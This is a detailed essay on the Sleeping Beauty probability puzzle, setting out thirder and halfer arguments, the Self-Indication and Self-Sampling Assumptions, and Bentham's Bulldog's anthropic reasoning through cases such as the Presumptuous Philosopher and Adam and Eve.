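# Bentham's Bulldog's case for one third in the Sleeping Beauty problem

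## The puzzle and the answers of Elga and Lewis

Bentham's Bulldog is the pen name of Matthew Adelstein, who writes a philosophy newsletter on Substack. He has a philosophy degree from the University of Michigan and was a visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought from February to July 2026, according to Forethought's page *Matthew Adelstein*. He thinks the answer to the Sleeping Beauty problem, a much disputed puzzle about probability and memory loss, is 1/3. He derives this answer from the Self-Indication Assumption, a general rule for reasoning from one's own existence.

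The experiment goes as follows. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday. After each waking they put her back to sleep with a drug that erases her memory of it, so a Tuesday waking feels to her exactly like a Monday one. Beauty knows all of this beforehand. When she wakes, nobody tells her the day or the result of the toss. What should her credence be that the coin landed heads? (A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1.)

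Elga introduced the puzzle to philosophers in a five-page paper, *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (2000). He credits the name to Robert Stalnaker, who had come across examples of this kind in unpublished work by Arnold Zuboff, and he notes that a version had already appeared in a 1997 paper on decisions under imperfect recall. He adds that the drug need not exist, as long as Beauty believes the set-up. In *The Sleeping Beauty Controversy* (2017), the mathematician Peter Winkler counted about a hundred articles on the problem and judged that 1/3 had become the dominant answer.

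A quick argument for 1/2 is that Beauty's credence in heads was 1/2 on Sunday and she knew she would wake whatever happened, so waking gives her no reason to change it. A quick argument for 1/3 counts wakings. If the researchers run the experiment 100 times, Beauty will wake about 150 times, and about 50 of those wakings will follow heads, so any given waking has a 1/3 chance of being a heads waking. Halfers, who answer 1/2, reply that one should count tosses instead, since asking someone twice about a coin does not change how it fell. These arguments don't settle the question, but Elga's own argument for 1/3 needs neither long-run frequencies nor bets.

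### Elga's argument

Beauty doesn't know how the coin fell or what day it is. Even if she knew the entire history of the experiment, she might still not know which part of it she was living through. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) illustrates this kind of ignorance with a case from the philosopher David Lewis. Two gods know every fact about their world, including that one god sits on the tallest mountain throwing manna and the other sits on the coldest mountain throwing thunderbolts, but neither knows which god he is.

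To handle such beliefs, philosophers divide credence among centres as well as among possible worlds. A centre is a person at a time in a possible world. On waking, Beauty could be at any of three:

- H1: the coin landed heads and it is Monday.
- T1: the coin landed tails and it is Monday.
- T2: the coin landed tails and it is Tuesday.

T1 and T2 belong to the same possible world and differ only in which day it is. Let P be the credences Beauty ought to have on waking. Since H1 is the only centre in which the coin lands heads, her credence in heads should be P(H1).

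Elga first compares the two tails centres, T1 and T2. Suppose someone tells Beauty that the coin landed tails, so she knows she is at one of them. The two feel the same to her, and the same facts about the world hold at both, so even a highly restricted principle of indifference requires her to divide her credence equally. That is, P(T1 | T1 or T2) = 1/2, where the bar means "given that". It follows that P(T1) = P(T2) before anyone tells her how the coin landed.

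He then compares the two Monday centres, H1 and T1. The researchers could toss the coin before or after the first waking, because they need the result only when they decide whether to wake her on Tuesday. Elga holds that the timing should make no difference to Beauty's credence, so he supposes that they toss it on Monday night and that she knows this. If someone tells her it is Monday, her credence in H1 becomes her credence that a fair coin, not yet tossed, will land heads, which should be 1/2. So P(H1 | H1 or T1) = 1/2, and therefore P(H1) = P(T1).

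All three centres therefore have equal credence, and since the credences sum to 1, each is 1/3. Bentham's Bulldog remarks in passing in *The Closed Eyes Argument For Thirding* that Elga's paper settled the issue.

Elga thought it strange that Beauty's credence in heads falls from 1/2 to 1/3 when she wakes. He agreed that waking gives her no new information, by which he meant evidence that rules out possible worlds. Nothing has gone wrong with her mind either, since on Monday she has not yet taken the drug. He explained the change by arguing that her position in time has become relevant to how the coin landed. On Sunday, being unsure whether it was 1:01 or 1:02 would not have affected her credence in heads. On waking, her credence in heads is 1/2 given that it is Monday and 0 given that it is Tuesday. Her overall credence is the average of the two, weighted by how likely she thinks each day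 is: 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 0 = 1/3.

Elga's answer conflicts with Reflection, Bas van Fraassen's principle that your credence now should match the credence you expect to hold later if you will only gain evidence. On Sunday, Beauty gives heads 1/2 but is certain that she will give it 1/3 on Monday. Elga took this as a counterexample to the principle. Winkler makes the conflict look less alarming with a case that involves no memory loss. Fred lives in a town where a siren sounds at exactly 7:00 if snow has closed the school. He wakes early, with no clock, and thinks a snow day 50 per cent likely. As the silence goes on, his estimate falls, perhaps to 1/3 by 6:59. Fred knows in advance that his estimate will be lower at 6:59, but he is right not to lower it yet, because he won't be able to tell when 6:59 has come. Beauty can't tell when Monday has come either. Once someone tells her that it is Monday,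 her credence in heads should, by Elga's argument, return to the 1/2 she gave it on Sunday.

### Lewis's reply

Lewis answered in 2001 in the same journal, *Analysis*, with a short paper called *Sleeping Beauty: Reply to Elga*. He accepted the three centres and agreed that T1 and T2 should get equal credence. He argued that Beauty's credence in heads was 1/2 on Sunday and that only new evidence about how the coin landed should change it. On waking, she learns only that she is at H1, T1 or T2. She was certain to find herself at one of them however the coin landed, so this is not evidence about the toss. P(H1) therefore stays at 1/2, and T1 and T2 get 1/4 each.

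Bradley (2012), in *Four Problems about Self-Locating Belief*, supports the crucial step with an urn example. The urn is certain to contain a small ball, and if a coin landed tails it also contains a large one. You open a hole that only small balls fit through, shake the urn, and a small ball comes out. That was going to happen either way, so you have learned nothing about the coin. Bradley argues that the same is true of Beauty's waking, because evidence favours tails only if it is more likely given tails than given heads, and she wakes with probability 1 either way.

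Much depends on what her evidence is. She was already certain that she would wake at some point in the experiment. Many thirders, as defenders of 1/3 are called, say that she also learns "I am awake now". Winkler imagines a device in the bedroom that shows the number of days since the asteroid impact at Chicxulub. Beauty reads 24,120,373,498. She cannot convert that into a day of the week, but she now knows that she is awake on that particular day, and on Sunday she did not know that she would be. If the number is as likely to belong to the Monday as to the Tuesday, then the probability that she would be awake on that day was 1/2 if the coin landed heads and 1 if it landed tails, which lowers the probability of heads to 1/3. A halfer can answer that she was bound to read some number, and that a number which means nothing to her should not change how likely she thinks heads is. Neither side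 can refute the other without assuming something about how to treat "now", which is what they disagree about.

Lewis's answer has a consequence that he stated openly. Suppose someone tells Beauty that it is Monday. That rules out T2, and her credence in heads becomes

P(H1 | H1 or T1) = (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3.

A Lewisian halfer holds that Beauty should give heads a probability of 1/2 on waking and 2/3 after learning that it is Monday. The coin can be tossed after she learns this, so on Lewis's view she should be twice as confident of heads as of tails even when she knows that the coin is fair and that nobody has tossed it yet.

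Lewis defended the 2/3 by appealing to a proviso in his own rule, the Principal Principle. The rule says that your credence in an outcome should equal what you know its objective chance to be, provided you have no inadmissible evidence, meaning evidence about how the chance event turns out that does not come by way of the chances. Someone who saw heads in a reliable crystal ball would have such evidence, and should not stay at 1/2 because the coin is fair. Lewis held that "it is Monday" is inadmissible for Beauty because she learns from it that she is not in the Tuesday waking, which lies in the future and will happen only if the coin lands tails. She therefore has evidence about the future, and the known chance of 1/2 no longer fixes her credence.

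Elga and Lewis agree that learning it is Monday should raise Beauty's credence in heads by 1/6. They disagree about when her credence should equal the known chance of heads. Elga's premise is that the two should be equal once she learns it is Monday, while Lewis's is that they should be equal when she wakes, before she learns the day.

Lewis's side of that exchange is harder to defend. A crystal ball is evidence because what appears in it depends on how the coin will land. Whether today is Monday doesn't depend on the coin in this way, since Beauty wakes on Monday whether it lands heads or tails, and an honest experimenter would make the same announcement before either result. Winkler asks how Beauty's credence could be anything but 1/2 if she knows the coin hasn't been tossed yet. The Adam and Eve cases, which Bentham's Bulldog relies on heavily, make the same oddity so extreme that it looks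 like a power over chance.

### The double halfer

The double halfer keeps Lewis's 1/2 on waking but rejects his 2/3, saying that Beauty should still give heads 1/2 after she learns that it is Monday. Winkler compares the three positions using the example of a sleeping pill. The pill works all night for half of those who take it. The others wake once in the night, fall asleep again, and do not remember this in the morning. Charlie takes the pill, wakes in a room with blackout shades, and cannot tell whether it is night or morning. A thirder would say he should assign probability 1/3 to the pill having worked, rising to 1/2 if he raises the shades and sees the sun. A Lewisian halfer would say that the probability should go from 1/2 to 2/3, and a double halfer would say that it should stay at 1/2.

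The double-halfer position has an arithmetic problem. If heads has credence 1/2 given that it is Monday, then H1 and T1 are equal. If H1 is also 1/2, T1 must be 1/2 too, which leaves no credence for Tuesday (T2). Winkler reports that Patrick Hawley accepts this and denies that Beauty should be uncertain what day it is. Most double halfers keep some credence in T2 and give up something else, usually conditionalization, the standard rule that when you learn a fact, you adopt the credences you previously held conditional on it. Mikaël Cozic holds that conditionalization is the wrong rule for Beauty. Joseph Halpern distinguishes the probability of heads given that it is Monday from its probability given that she learns it is Monday. In *Sleeping beauty and self-location*, Bostrom (2006) proposed a "hybrid" model with double-halfer answers. He conceded that it appears to violate conditionalization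 but argued that it does not.

Conditionalization needs some repair when beliefs concern the present time. Strictly applied, it never lets anyone lose a certainty, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, so someone certain at 11:30 that it is not yet noon would have to remain certain of it all afternoon. But the double halfer needs a larger departure from conditionalization. A comment under *The Closed Eyes Argument For Thirding* illustrates the problem. Suppose Beauty knows that someone is about to tell her the day. If she hears "Tuesday", her credence in tails rises to 1. If she hears "Monday", it stays at 1/2. So the news might raise her credence in tails and cannot lower it, which looks like a reason to have raised it already. If her credence is 1/2 in heads and Monday, 1/4 in tails and Monday, and 1/4 in tails and Tuesday, her expected credence in tails after the announcement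 is 3/4 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1 = 5/8, while her present credence is 1/2.

Another commenter doubts that such a requirement still applies when memories are erased. No drug acts between Beauty's waking and the announcement a few minutes later, so this doubt would be fair about the passage from Monday to Tuesday but not here. A more radical reply from the same discussion is that "today is Monday" and "today is Tuesday" are not rival possibilities, because after tails both wakings happen in the same run of the experiment. On this view, Beauty can no longer assign a probability to what day it is, though it seems perfectly reasonable for her to wonder about that.

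### Two general rules

Each of these answers follows from a general rule that also covers cases without drugs or coins. Nick Bostrom gave the two main rules their standard form. LessWrong's *Self-Indication Assumption* page defines the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) as the rule that one should reason as if "randomly selected from the set of all possible observers", weighted by how probable it is that they exist. Adelstein's academic paper *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* gives the rationale that a universe with more people is more likely to contain any particular person. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, defines the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA) as the rule that one should reason as if chosen at random from all the observers in a suitable reference class. SSA considers only observers who actually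 exist, so a larger population does not by itself make a world more probable.

Beauty is one person throughout, so for her case both rules must count centres instead of people. Write P₀(w) for the prior probability of a world w, N(w) for the number of centres in w that fit your evidence, and R(w) for the number of centres in w that belong to the reference class. Then your credence in w should be proportional to

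SIA: P₀(w) × N(w)

SSA: P₀(w) × N(w) / R(w)

Each world's credence is its weight divided by the sum of the weights over all worlds. The fitting centres in a world share its credence equally.

Beauty's priors are 1/2 for heads and 1/2 for tails. When she wakes, one centre fits her evidence in the heads world and two fit it in the tails world. Once she learns that it is Monday, one centre fits in each world. If the reference class contains only her wakings in the experiment, R is 1 for heads and 2 for tails, both before and after she learns the day.

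| Rule | Weights on waking (heads, tails) | Credence in heads | Weights after "it is Monday" (heads, tails) | Credence in heads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SIA | 1/2 × 1, 1/2 × 2 | 1/3 | 1/2 × 1, 1/2 × 1 | 1/2 |
| SSA, all of Beauty's wakings | 1/2 × 1/1, 1/2 × 2/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 × 1/1, 1/2 × 1/2 | 2/3 |
| SSA, only centres with her exact evidence | 1/2 × 1/1, 1/2 × 2/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 × 1/1, 1/2 × 1/1 | 1/2 |

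SIA reproduces Elga's numbers, SSA reproduces Lewis's, and the bottom row gives the double halfer's. In that row, the reference class shrinks as Beauty learns more, so the fraction is always 1 and evidence can only eliminate whole worlds.

SSA's answer also changes if the reference class grows. Suppose the class also includes eight waking moments of other people, the same eight in both worlds. Beauty's wakings are then 1 of 9 after heads and 2 of 10 after tails, and her credence in heads on waking drops to 5/14, or about 0.36. With thousands of outsiders in the class, it is very close to 1/3. A defender of SSA who wants to say 1/2 has to explain why people outside the laboratory do not count, and Bentham's Bulldog complains in *The Extremely Simple Explanation of the Self-Indication Assumption* that nothing principled fixes the class. Under SIA, her credence stays at 1/3 however many outsiders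 there are, because they are not centres Beauty might be.

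## How the Self-Indication Assumption gives one third

Bentham's Bulldog argues in *The Extremely Simple Explanation of the Self-Indication Assumption* that SIA follows from one more modest premise, which is that the relative odds of your being either of two centres do not depend on which other centres exist. This would answer the suspicion that someone picked SIA because it produces the right answers.

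### The derivation

Beauty wakes and compares heads-Monday (H1) with tails-Monday (T1). Under the premise, she can ignore the Tuesday waking, so she imagines an experiment without it. There she wakes once, on Monday, however the coin lands, and heads and tails are equally likely. So H1 and T1 are equally likely in the real experiment too.

Next she ignores T1 and compares H1 with tails-Tuesday (T2), as if tails would wake her on Tuesday only. There is again one waking either way, so H1 and T2 are equally likely.

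The three centres therefore have odds of 1:1:1. Their probabilities must sum to 1, so each gets 1/3, which gives heads 1/3 and tails 2/3.

Bentham's Bulldog applies the same argument to a coin toss that creates people. Heads creates person 1, and tails creates persons 2 and 3. You know that the toss created you, but not which person you are. You are as likely to be person 1 as person 2 if you ignore person 3, and as likely to be person 1 as person 3 if you ignore person 2. You are therefore equally likely to be any of the three, so the probability of heads is again 1/3.

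The method gives the SIA formula in every finite case. When you compare a centre in one world with a centre in another and ignore all other centres, each world has a single centre, so the odds between the two centres equal the prior odds between the worlds. Each centre therefore gets the prior weight of its world, and a world with N centres gets N times its prior. The method also assumes that your credences should match the priors when each world contains exactly one centre, which both SIA and SSA imply.

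### Where the halfer disagrees

SSA divides each world's prior probability among the centres in that world. The table compares the real experiment with a simpler one where Beauty wakes only on Monday. In both, the reference class includes only her wakings.

| Experiment | Rule | H1 | T1 | T2 | Odds of H1 to T1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monday waking only | SIA or SSA | 1/2 | 1/2 | – | 1:1 |
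| Extra Tuesday waking after tails | SIA | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1:1 |
| Extra Tuesday waking after tails | SSA | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2:1 |

Adding the Tuesday waking has to change either the credence in heads or the odds between the two Monday wakings. Under SIA the credence changes, and under SSA the odds do. A halfer thinks the credence in heads should stay fixed, since the researchers could add a hundred wakings after tails without making the coin any more likely to land tails.

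Bentham's Bulldog thinks his premise should be the default, and asks why the odds that he is Bob rather than James would depend on whether Fred exists. The example is most persuasive if all three live in the same world, where the odds don't depend on Fred. But SSA agrees about that case, because adding Fred shrinks Bob's share and James's share by the same proportion. SSA and SIA disagree only when the candidates belong to different worlds. Suppose that Bob exists if the coin lands heads, and James and Fred exist if it lands tails. Asking whether you are Bob or James is then partly asking how the coin landed, and a halfer sees nothing odd in James sharing the tails half of the probability with Fred.

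I don't think a halfer gets much independent reason to move from this premise.

Given the assumption about one-centre worlds, the premise and SIA are equivalent, so anyone who answers 1/2 has already rejected the premise. A reader with no settled view may still find the premise obvious, since a principle can be more obvious in one form than in another. Bentham's Bulldog calls the consideration "reasonably forceful" and allows that it may not settle the matter alone. He puts at least as much weight on the absurd results that he thinks follow from the rival views.

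Both Elga's argument and Bentham's Bulldog's need H1 and T1 to be equally likely, but Elga's is harder for halfers to resist on this point. Bentham's Bulldog supposes that the Tuesday waking was never going to happen, whereas Elga appeals to the known chance of an untossed coin. Lewis could agree that H1 and T1 would be equally likely in an experiment with no Tuesday waking, but to resist Elga he had to defend his credence of 2/3 in heads after learning that it is Monday.

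### One third without SIA

*Anthropic decision theory* (2011) calls SIA the thirder position. SIA gives 1/3, but a thirder can reject SIA. Elga's premises concern one woman who certainly exists and a coin with a known chance. They don't require anyone to treat their own existence as evidence of a universe with many people.

In *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers*, Barlow (2024) generalised Elga's two premises to experiments in which chance decides which of several cells contain an observer. The first becomes a principle of indifference among the occupied cells, and the second becomes a principle about shared information. Suppose someone outside telephones a cell and the occupant answers. The caller knows that this cell is occupied, the occupant knows that she is in it, and they can tell each other anything else they know, so they should agree about the coin. In Beauty's case, a caller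 who rings on Monday always gets an answer, so he learns nothing about the toss and his credence in heads stays at 1/2. Beauty's credence in heads should therefore also be 1/2 once she knows that it is Monday.

Barlow proved that under mild conditions these two principles fix a unique set of probabilities, which gives Beauty 1/3 on waking. Halfers want a third principle, that an observer's probability for the coin should equal that of an outsider who knows only that at least one cell has an occupant, but all three can hold together only if the number of observers does not depend on chance. Framing the dispute this way is more useful than asking whether to ignore other centres, because the Lewisian halfer has to explain why two people who have pooled everything they know should disagree about a coin.

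Neal reaches 1/3 without SIA or SSA. His method, Full Non-indexical Conditioning, is to condition on everything you remember and perceive, but only as the fact that somebody with those memories exists. You leave out the information that this somebody is you. Beauty's wakings will differ in small ways: a fly on the wall may crawl up on Monday and down on Tuesday, and her heart rate won't be exactly the same. Let ε be the tiny probability that any given waking includes exactly the experiences she is having now. After heads, there is one opportunity for them to occur, with probability ε. After tails, there are two, so the probability is 1 − (1 − ε)² = 2ε − ε². Her credence in heads is then

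ε / (ε + 2ε − ε²) = 1 / (3 − ε),

which is 1/3 for all practical purposes.

The result depends on those small differences. If the two tails wakings had to be identical in every detail, the second would add no new opportunity, and the answer would be 1/2. Neal thinks such an experiment is arguably impossible in principle. Halfers can also reply to the fly example, as they do to Winkler's day counter, that Beauty was bound to see something.

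To show that the answer does not depend on drugs, Neal describes a sailor who visits two ports, each home to a woman who wants to have his child. He tosses a coin. If it lands tails, he has a child with each of them. If it lands heads, he has a child only with the woman whose city comes first in a guidebook he has not read. You are his child, and you don't know which city comes first. Your mother would have had his child with probability 1/2 given heads and 1 given tails, so your credence in heads should be 1/3. If you then learn that your city is listed first, your credence should return to 1/2, just as Beauty's does when she learns that it is Monday. A halfer can accept all of this but deny the parallel, because Beauty can't pick out "this waking" without assuming that she is awake, whereas you can pick out your mother without assuming that she had a child.

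In Neal's other case, which is harder to dismiss, Beauty has a companion, the Prince. The researchers wake him on both days however the coin lands, and erase his memory in between. When the Prince wakes and finds Beauty awake too, he should assign heads a probability of 1/3, because he had a 1/2 chance of finding her awake if the coin landed heads and was certain to find her awake if it landed tails. Beauty can talk to him and knows everything he knows, so if she still says 1/2, she has to hold that she shouldn't accept his reasoning even though it is right for him.

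### Souls and personal identity

In his derivation, Bentham's Bulldog takes the people who exist in each world at each time and asks how likely you are to be each of them. Critics often suspect that SIA assumes a store of souls waiting for bodies, so that a world with more bodies gives your soul a better chance of getting one, but he says his derivation doesn't need that assumption. It also doesn't depend on whether you could have had different parents, or on what makes you the same person you were yesterday. It only requires that the question "which of these am I?" makes sense, which he defends with an example. Suppose there are seven copies of you, and someone will torture six of them in an hour. You can sensibly wonder whether you are one of the six, and your credence that you are should be 6/7.

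He is right that the derivation doesn't need souls, although halfers can also accept the 6/7, since all seven copies live in one world. People tend to return to the picture of waiting candidates when they explain why a larger population makes your own existence more likely. One commenter on the essay compares people to licence plates. God puts a plate in one house if a coin lands heads, and a different plate in each of a million houses if it lands tails. You learn that your car's plate is in a house, which favours tails by a million to one. That is correct, but the plate was already yours before God chose any houses, whereas nobody was waiting to find out whether a coin would create them.

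### The Presumptuous Philosopher

SIA also applies to theories of the universe, and the best-known objection to it comes from such a case. Bostrom imagines that physicists in the year 2100 have two theories left, which the evidence supports equally. The universe contains a trillion trillion observers on the first theory and a trillion trillion trillion on the second. The physicists are preparing a simple experiment to decide between them when a philosopher tells them not to bother, because the second theory is about a trillion times more likely. SIA implies this because the priors are equal and the populations are 10²⁴ and 10³⁶, which makes the odds 10¹² to 1 in favor of the second theory.

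Neal points out that such a philosopher would keep believing the populous theory despite almost any experimental result, because fraud, incompetence or bad luck would always be a more likely explanation. If an experiment favoured the smaller universe by a million to one, the philosopher would still think the larger one a million times more likely.

Bentham's Bulldog doesn't find this especially counterintuitive. In *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed*, he says that the philosopher is updating on the evidence of his own existence. He compares this to a case with an enormous number of eggs, where either all of them hatch into people or only a few million do. If you hatch, you should strongly favour the hypothesis that they all hatch. He adds that nobody would doubt this if the people in the eggs had first had a few seconds to think about their chances, and that those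 few seconds surely can't make the difference.

A halfer can reply that the seconds of thought inside the egg are decisive. Someone who thinks inside an egg already exists, and can later learn that her egg has hatched when it might not have. Without those seconds, she could not have wondered beforehand whether she would hatch. The egg example therefore assumes candidates who exist before they hatch, an assumption Bentham's Bulldog's derivation did not need.

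He also argues, as does the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, that nobody should be certain of SIA. Suppose you have 90 per cent credence in SIA and 10 per cent in a rule that treats the two theories as equally likely. Your credence in the smaller universe is then about 5 per cent, and a million-to-one experimental result in its favour would raise the odds on it to more than 50,000 to one. So a sensible believer in SIA would want the experiment done. But she would want it because of her doubts about SIA, whereas the objection was to what SIA implies when someone follows it.

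Carlsmith, who prefers SIA to SSA, concedes more. He agrees that this is a bad result but suggests it may be worth accepting because the alternatives are worse. SSA has its own version of the presumptuous philosopher problem. In an example that Bentham's Bulldog models on Carlsmith's, archaeologists find strong evidence that quadrillions of prehistoric humans once lived, all much like us. A believer in SSA would have reason to tell them that their data must be wrong, because with so many people in the past it would be surprising to find ourselves living so late. This is a fair objection to SSA, but it doesn't help SIA against a thirder who rejects both.

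It is less clear whether Neal's method escapes the problem. He thinks it is correct to favour the more crowded universe when theories disagree about how densely observers fill a universe of a given size, but that no clear conclusion follows when they disagree about the size. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, object that his method still leads to inappropriate conclusions about life elsewhere, much like the philosopher's. They multiply Neal's probability that someone with your memories exists by the probability that you would be the one selected from all the observers there are. A larger population raises the first probability and lowers the second, so population size alone no longer counts as evidence.

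Their correction matters for Beauty too. If the reference class contains only her wakings, the terms are ε × 1 for heads and about 2ε × 1/2 for tails, so her credence in heads returns to 1/2. But Brewer and colleagues recommend a large reference class, which brings her credence close to 1/3 again, as it does under SSA.

### Infinitely many people

Bentham's Bulldog takes SIA further than Bostrom's philosopher does. Suppose someone rolls a 100-sided die. If it lands on any number from 1 to 99, one person is created, and if it lands on 100, infinitely many are. If you exist as a result, what should you think the die showed?

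If a roll of 100 creates n people, SIA gives a credence of 99 / (99 + n) to the die having landed between 1 and 99. That is 1/2 when n = 99 and about 1 in 10,000 when n = 1,000,000, and it falls to zero as n grows without limit. In Bentham's Bulldog's version, a roll of 100 creates infinitely many people. Each gets 1/99 of the weight of the single person a lower roll would create, so together they get all the probability. Similarly, in physics, if you begin with any ordinary credence that the universe contains infinitely many people you might be, SIA raises it to 1. He also uses SIA to argue for God, because God would be likelier than a godless universe to produce so many people.

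Barlow gives this as one reason the puzzle remains open. The halfer's difficulties appear quickly, while the thirder's appear only when the same methods, with some plausible extensions, lead to certainty, before any observation, that the universe is infinite.

Bentham's Bulldog replies that a real person should keep some doubt about SIA, and so should not be certain. He also argues that infinity causes trouble everywhere. *Breaking The Fourth Wall* quotes Carlsmith's remark that SIA is at least in "respectable company", since theories of rational choice and of the value of populations also go wrong in infinite cases. Bentham's Bulldog suspects that either infinity creates paradoxes with no precise answers or a better way of thinking about it will make the puzzles disappear.

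That reply is reasonable but incomplete, because the method that gave Beauty 1/3 also fails in the die case. She scaled three equal weights so that they summed to 1, and infinitely many equal weights can't be scaled that way. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that your probability of being any particular one of the infinitely many people could be zero or infinitesimal, meaning positive but smaller than any positive real number. He admits that infinitesimals would probably mean giving up countable additivity, the standard rule that the probability of a list of exclusive possibilities is the sum of their separate probabilities. Zeros also require giving it up if you can list the people as first, second, third and so on, because the zeros add up to zero, not 1.

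He answers that anyone who takes an infinite universe seriously has to assign probabilities in it, and that he can use the same method. But other people can treat an infinite universe as one possibility among several, while SIA makes it certain and gives no way to compare the probabilities of different infinite universes. If a coin creates one infinite batch of people on heads and two on tails, both weights are infinite, so the odds are undefined.

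## The Adam and Eve cases against halfers

Bentham's Bulldog accepts SIA despite its problems with infinity partly because he thinks its rivals give wrong answers in small, finite cases. The best known of these cases come from Bostrom, who rejects SIA. In *Paradoxes of the Self-Sampling Assumption*, a chapter of his book *Anthropic Bias*, he tells three stories about the first two people, Adam and Eve. In each, they know that they are the first and that if they have a child, they will have billions of descendants. The reference class contains every intelligent observer who ever lives.

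### The serpent, the deer and the card

A serpent tells Adam and Eve that they can sleep together without worrying about pregnancy. If Eve conceives, it argues, they will have been the first two of billions of people, which would be astonishing. If she doesn't, they are the only people who will ever exist, so they were certain to be among the first two. Their early position is therefore evidence that she won't conceive.

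Suppose the prior probability of pregnancy is 1/2 and a child would bring the total to 2 billion people. Under SSA, Eve's probability of being among the first two is 1 if there is no child and 2 in 2 billion, or 10⁻⁹, if there is. Her credence in pregnancy is therefore

(1/2 × 10⁻⁹) / (1/2 × 10⁻⁹ + 1/2 × 1) ≈ 10⁻⁹.

Medical statistics can't help Eve, because they set her prior at 1/2 and the factor of a billion then outweighs it. SIA adds a second factor: before Eve takes her position into account, the populous world starts with a billion times the weight because it has a billion times as many people she might be. The two factors cancel, and her credence returns to 1/2.

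In the next story, Adam is tired of hunting. He and Eve resolve to have a child, using a method that is certain to work, unless a wounded deer limps past their cave that morning. The prior chance that a deer will come is 1 in 10,000. If having a child would again lead to 2 billion people, SSA makes the odds about 100,000 to 1 that a deer will come, so Adam can expect one without hunting.

The event can also be in the past. Adam shuffles a deck of cards, and later that morning Eve, who hasn't seen them, decides she wants the top card to be the queen of spades. To get this, the couple resolve to have a child unless it is. The chance that the queen was on top was 1 in 52, but under SSA the odds are now about 20 million to 1 that it is.

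One might call this reverse telekinesis, because the couple attach an enormous consequence to one outcome, and that consequence seems to make the outcome that would cause it less likely. *SIA Is Just Being a Bayesian About the Fact That One Exists* gives a larger-scale version in which a believer in SSA makes a supernova unlikely by resolving to procreate only if one occurs.

### Is it really a power?

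Bostrom denies that SSA gives Adam any strange powers. It gives him a reason to expect a deer, but it doesn't let him make one come. If a real Adam had tried the plan, Bostrom argues, almost certainly no deer would have come, because the most similar world in which he tries it has the same laws of nature as ours and the same deer in the same places. We can work this out because we know that many people were born after Adam. He doesn't know that, so his expectation would be rational but mistaken. His decision would be a sign of a deer in the way that a falling barometer is a sign of rain. Any method of reasoning from probabilities misleads a few people in unusual positions, and being one of the first two humans is a very unusual position.

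In *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* (*Synthese*, 2024), Adelstein replies that this misses the objection. Suppose a theory required anyone who felt lucky to give heads a 90 per cent probability. The theory would be wrong because feeling lucky doesn't support that credence, whether or not the theory misled anyone. Similarly, Adam shouldn't expect the deer. This reply is right, so the objection to SSA needs no claim about causation. Bostrom partly agrees, since he still calls the advice to Adam and Eve deeply counterintuitive.

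Another defence is that such situations won't arise. Milan Ćirković compares Adam to a time traveller who sets out to kill his own grandfather. Something will stop the time traveller, so perhaps Adam should likewise expect to drop his plan, or to have few descendants even if no deer comes. Bostrom makes a similar point about a world government that resolves to found huge space colonies if certain gamma-ray bursts occur. Under SSA, the government should expect the bursts not to happen, but we should also think it astronomically unlikely that any government will ever carry out such a policy.

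Adelstein replies with a case that is harder to answer. A device will destroy the world only if a random number between 1 and 50 comes up 47. The world faces few other threats and will have a long and populous future if the device doesn't destroy it. The most likely way for the total population to stay small is for 47 to come up, so Ćirković's reasoner should expect 47. Adelstein also finds it strange that Adam should expect to abstain from sex merely because sex would bring him many descendants.

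### Does every alternative to SIA have this result?

Adelstein argues that the problem extends beyond SSA, as the paper's title implies, and that everyone who rejects SIA must accept the Adam and Eve results. With them comes the doomsday argument, which applies the serpent's reasoning to us. If humanity will number either 100 billion or 100 quadrillion, and you are among the first 100 billion, your early position favours the smaller total by a million to one.

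He argues for this by imagining an Adam who doesn't know who he is or when he lives. Adam thinks it equally likely that the first human has no descendants and that the first human has enough to bring the total to 10 billion. Since he rejects SIA, his own existence doesn't move him towards the larger number. He reasons that he is certain to be the first human if there is only one, and has a 1 in 10 billion chance of being the first otherwise. When a voice from the heavens tells him that he is the first, he must become almost certain that he will have no descendants. Suppose God adds that he will make Adam a wife and give them billions of offspring unless 20 coins all land heads. Adam should then expect 20 heads, although the chance of that is about one in a million.

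The Adam case can be used to derive SIA. Let a and b be Adam's credences, before the voice, in a small world of n people and a large world of N. If he is equally likely to be anyone in a given world, then once he learns that he is the first, the odds between the worlds are a/n to b/N. Suppose the worlds depend on a fair coin that nobody has tossed yet, and that his credence should match the chance. Then a/n = b/N, so b/a = N/n. His earlier credences had to be proportional to population, which is SIA. Weighting worlds by the square root of their population isn't enough, because the serpent can still promise Eve that her risk is only about 1 in 30,000.

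This is Elga's argument with people in place of wakings. Elga's premise that T1 and T2 are equally likely becomes the premise that Adam is equally likely to be anyone in his world. Elga's premise about an untossed coin on Monday becomes the premise that Adam should match his credence to the known chance. So the Adam and Eve cases don't give thirders a separate argument for one third, but they make Elga's premise about the untossed coin much harder to deny.

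The algebra also shows which views avoid this result. Neal's method, which conditions on the fact that somebody has Adam's memories, is not SIA, yet it leaves the risk of pregnancy at 1/2, because somebody has those memories whether or not Eve conceives. The claim about every alternative is therefore too strong, although Neal's method avoids the result by favouring populous worlds much as SIA does when Adam is ignorant of his position. Other views do not let Adam update on being first. Adelstein describes one such view, from David Builes, as "heads I win, tails we're even," because it lets evidence count for a large population but not against one. He argues that if the voice had told Adam he was the five-billionth human, Adam would have been certain of a large population, so hearing that he is the first has to count against one.

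Still others exclude future people from the reference class. Adelstein asks what is special about current people, and adds that the problem returns anyway because Adam can wonder whether he is one of the later people. It also doesn't help to say that Adam could not have been born at any other time, because even a philosopher who thinks that everything happens necessarily should suspect a poker player of cheating after ten royal flushes in a row.

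The proof is also limited to cases with a known chance for Adam's credence to match. The two theories in the Presumptuous Philosopher case have no such chance, so someone who refuses to favour the populous universe there isn't thereby making a prediction about any coin.

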